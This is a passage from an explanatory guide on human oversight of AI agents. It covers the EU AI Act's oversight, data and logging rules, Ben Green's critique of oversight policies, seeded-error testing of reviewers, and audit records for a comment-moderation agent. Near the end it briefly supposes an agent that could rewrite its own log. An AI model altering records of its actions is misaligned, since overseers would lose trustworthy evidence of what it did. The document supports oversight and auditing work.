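The best arrangement may also vary from item to item. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied online fact-checking and found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet generally gave its predictions too little weight. They propose using data on how people respond to the AI to decide which cases to automate and when to show people its prediction. A team could add this case-by-case division as a fourth arrangement in its comparison.

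### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and requires human oversight of "high-risk" ones. Its data rules also apply to these systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for certain uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, student assessment and law enforcement. The news site's comment filter is probably not high-risk, but a model that ranks job applicants usually would be.

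Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision.

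Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Providers must manage how they prepare it, including annotation, labelling and cleaning, and must look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The article doesn't require people to do the labelling. A provider whose agent labels job applications would still have to show how it controlled the quality of those labels. A seeded-error test or a test set labelled independently by people would be good evidence.

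The EU AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore let an agent run training experiments for a recruitment model on stored data without meeting the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Once the laboratory sells the model, Article 10 applies to the data used to develop it, so the laboratory must have records of that data by then.

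The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the date in the current consolidated text, since older guides may give the original schedule.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

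Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect. Green argues that such policies can do harm because they make faulty systems look acceptable. Suppose a city wants to buy software that predicts which families are committing benefit fraud. Critics point out its errors, and the city replies that a caseworker will make every final decision. If caseworkers mostly follow the score, the promise has helped the city justify the purchase without protecting the families, and the caseworkers may get the blame for the software's errors.

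Green wants agencies first to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan.

Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but would keep human oversight and give the overseers better support, since agents can take harmful actions that nobody foresaw in testing. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how often people override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. These reports would supply some of the evidence Green asks for.

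Another response is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people can fill many roles in these systems, and that regulators should specify which one they want. A benefits applicant may be entitled to a hearing with someone who can listen and take responsibility, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. A catch rate would not measure whether the applicant got such a hearing, but the agency could check whether the official had the time and authority to change the outcome.

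These replies answer Green only where someone has tested the reviewer. An untested reviewer gives no assurance about a system, and even knowing that a reviewer catches 70% of errors doesn't settle whether a city should be scoring families for fraud at all.

### Records of who decided what

When a decision goes wrong, anyone investigating it needs a record of what the agent did and how people reviewed its work, as well as the name of the person who approved it. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, found that existing guidelines often mention audit trails, but few explain how to reconstruct what an agent did between its instructions and its answer. It suggests recording the sources the agent used, the tools it called, the decisions it left to people, and the points where a safeguard or escalation rule took effect.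 *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes logging what kind of human review each output received, how much AI helped with that review, what defects the output had, and whether they were found before or after it went into use.

For one removed comment, the news site's record could look like this.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | The comment as posted, with its thread |
| Proposal | "Abusive", confidence 0.91, with the versions of the model, prompt and guidelines |
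| What the reviewer saw | The comment and the agent's label, but not the thread |
| Decision | Moderator 14 answered "unsure" before seeing the label and "abusive" after, taking 12 seconds in total |
| Authority | The rule that lets one moderator remove a comment |
| Outcome | A senior moderator restored the comment on appeal, because the guidelines didn't cover sarcasm |

The moderator made the final decision, but the record also shows who designed the screen that left out the thread and who was responsible for the guidelines. The site should similarly record who makes decisions that affect many comments at once, including who set the confidence threshold, who approved the agent's goal, and who decided how many comments a moderator must review each hour.

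For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires automatic logs of events, and both providers and users must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Teams may need to keep some records longer, since a labelling error can be discovered a year later in a model trained on the data. The agent should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, because a log it can rewrite is weak evidence of what it did.
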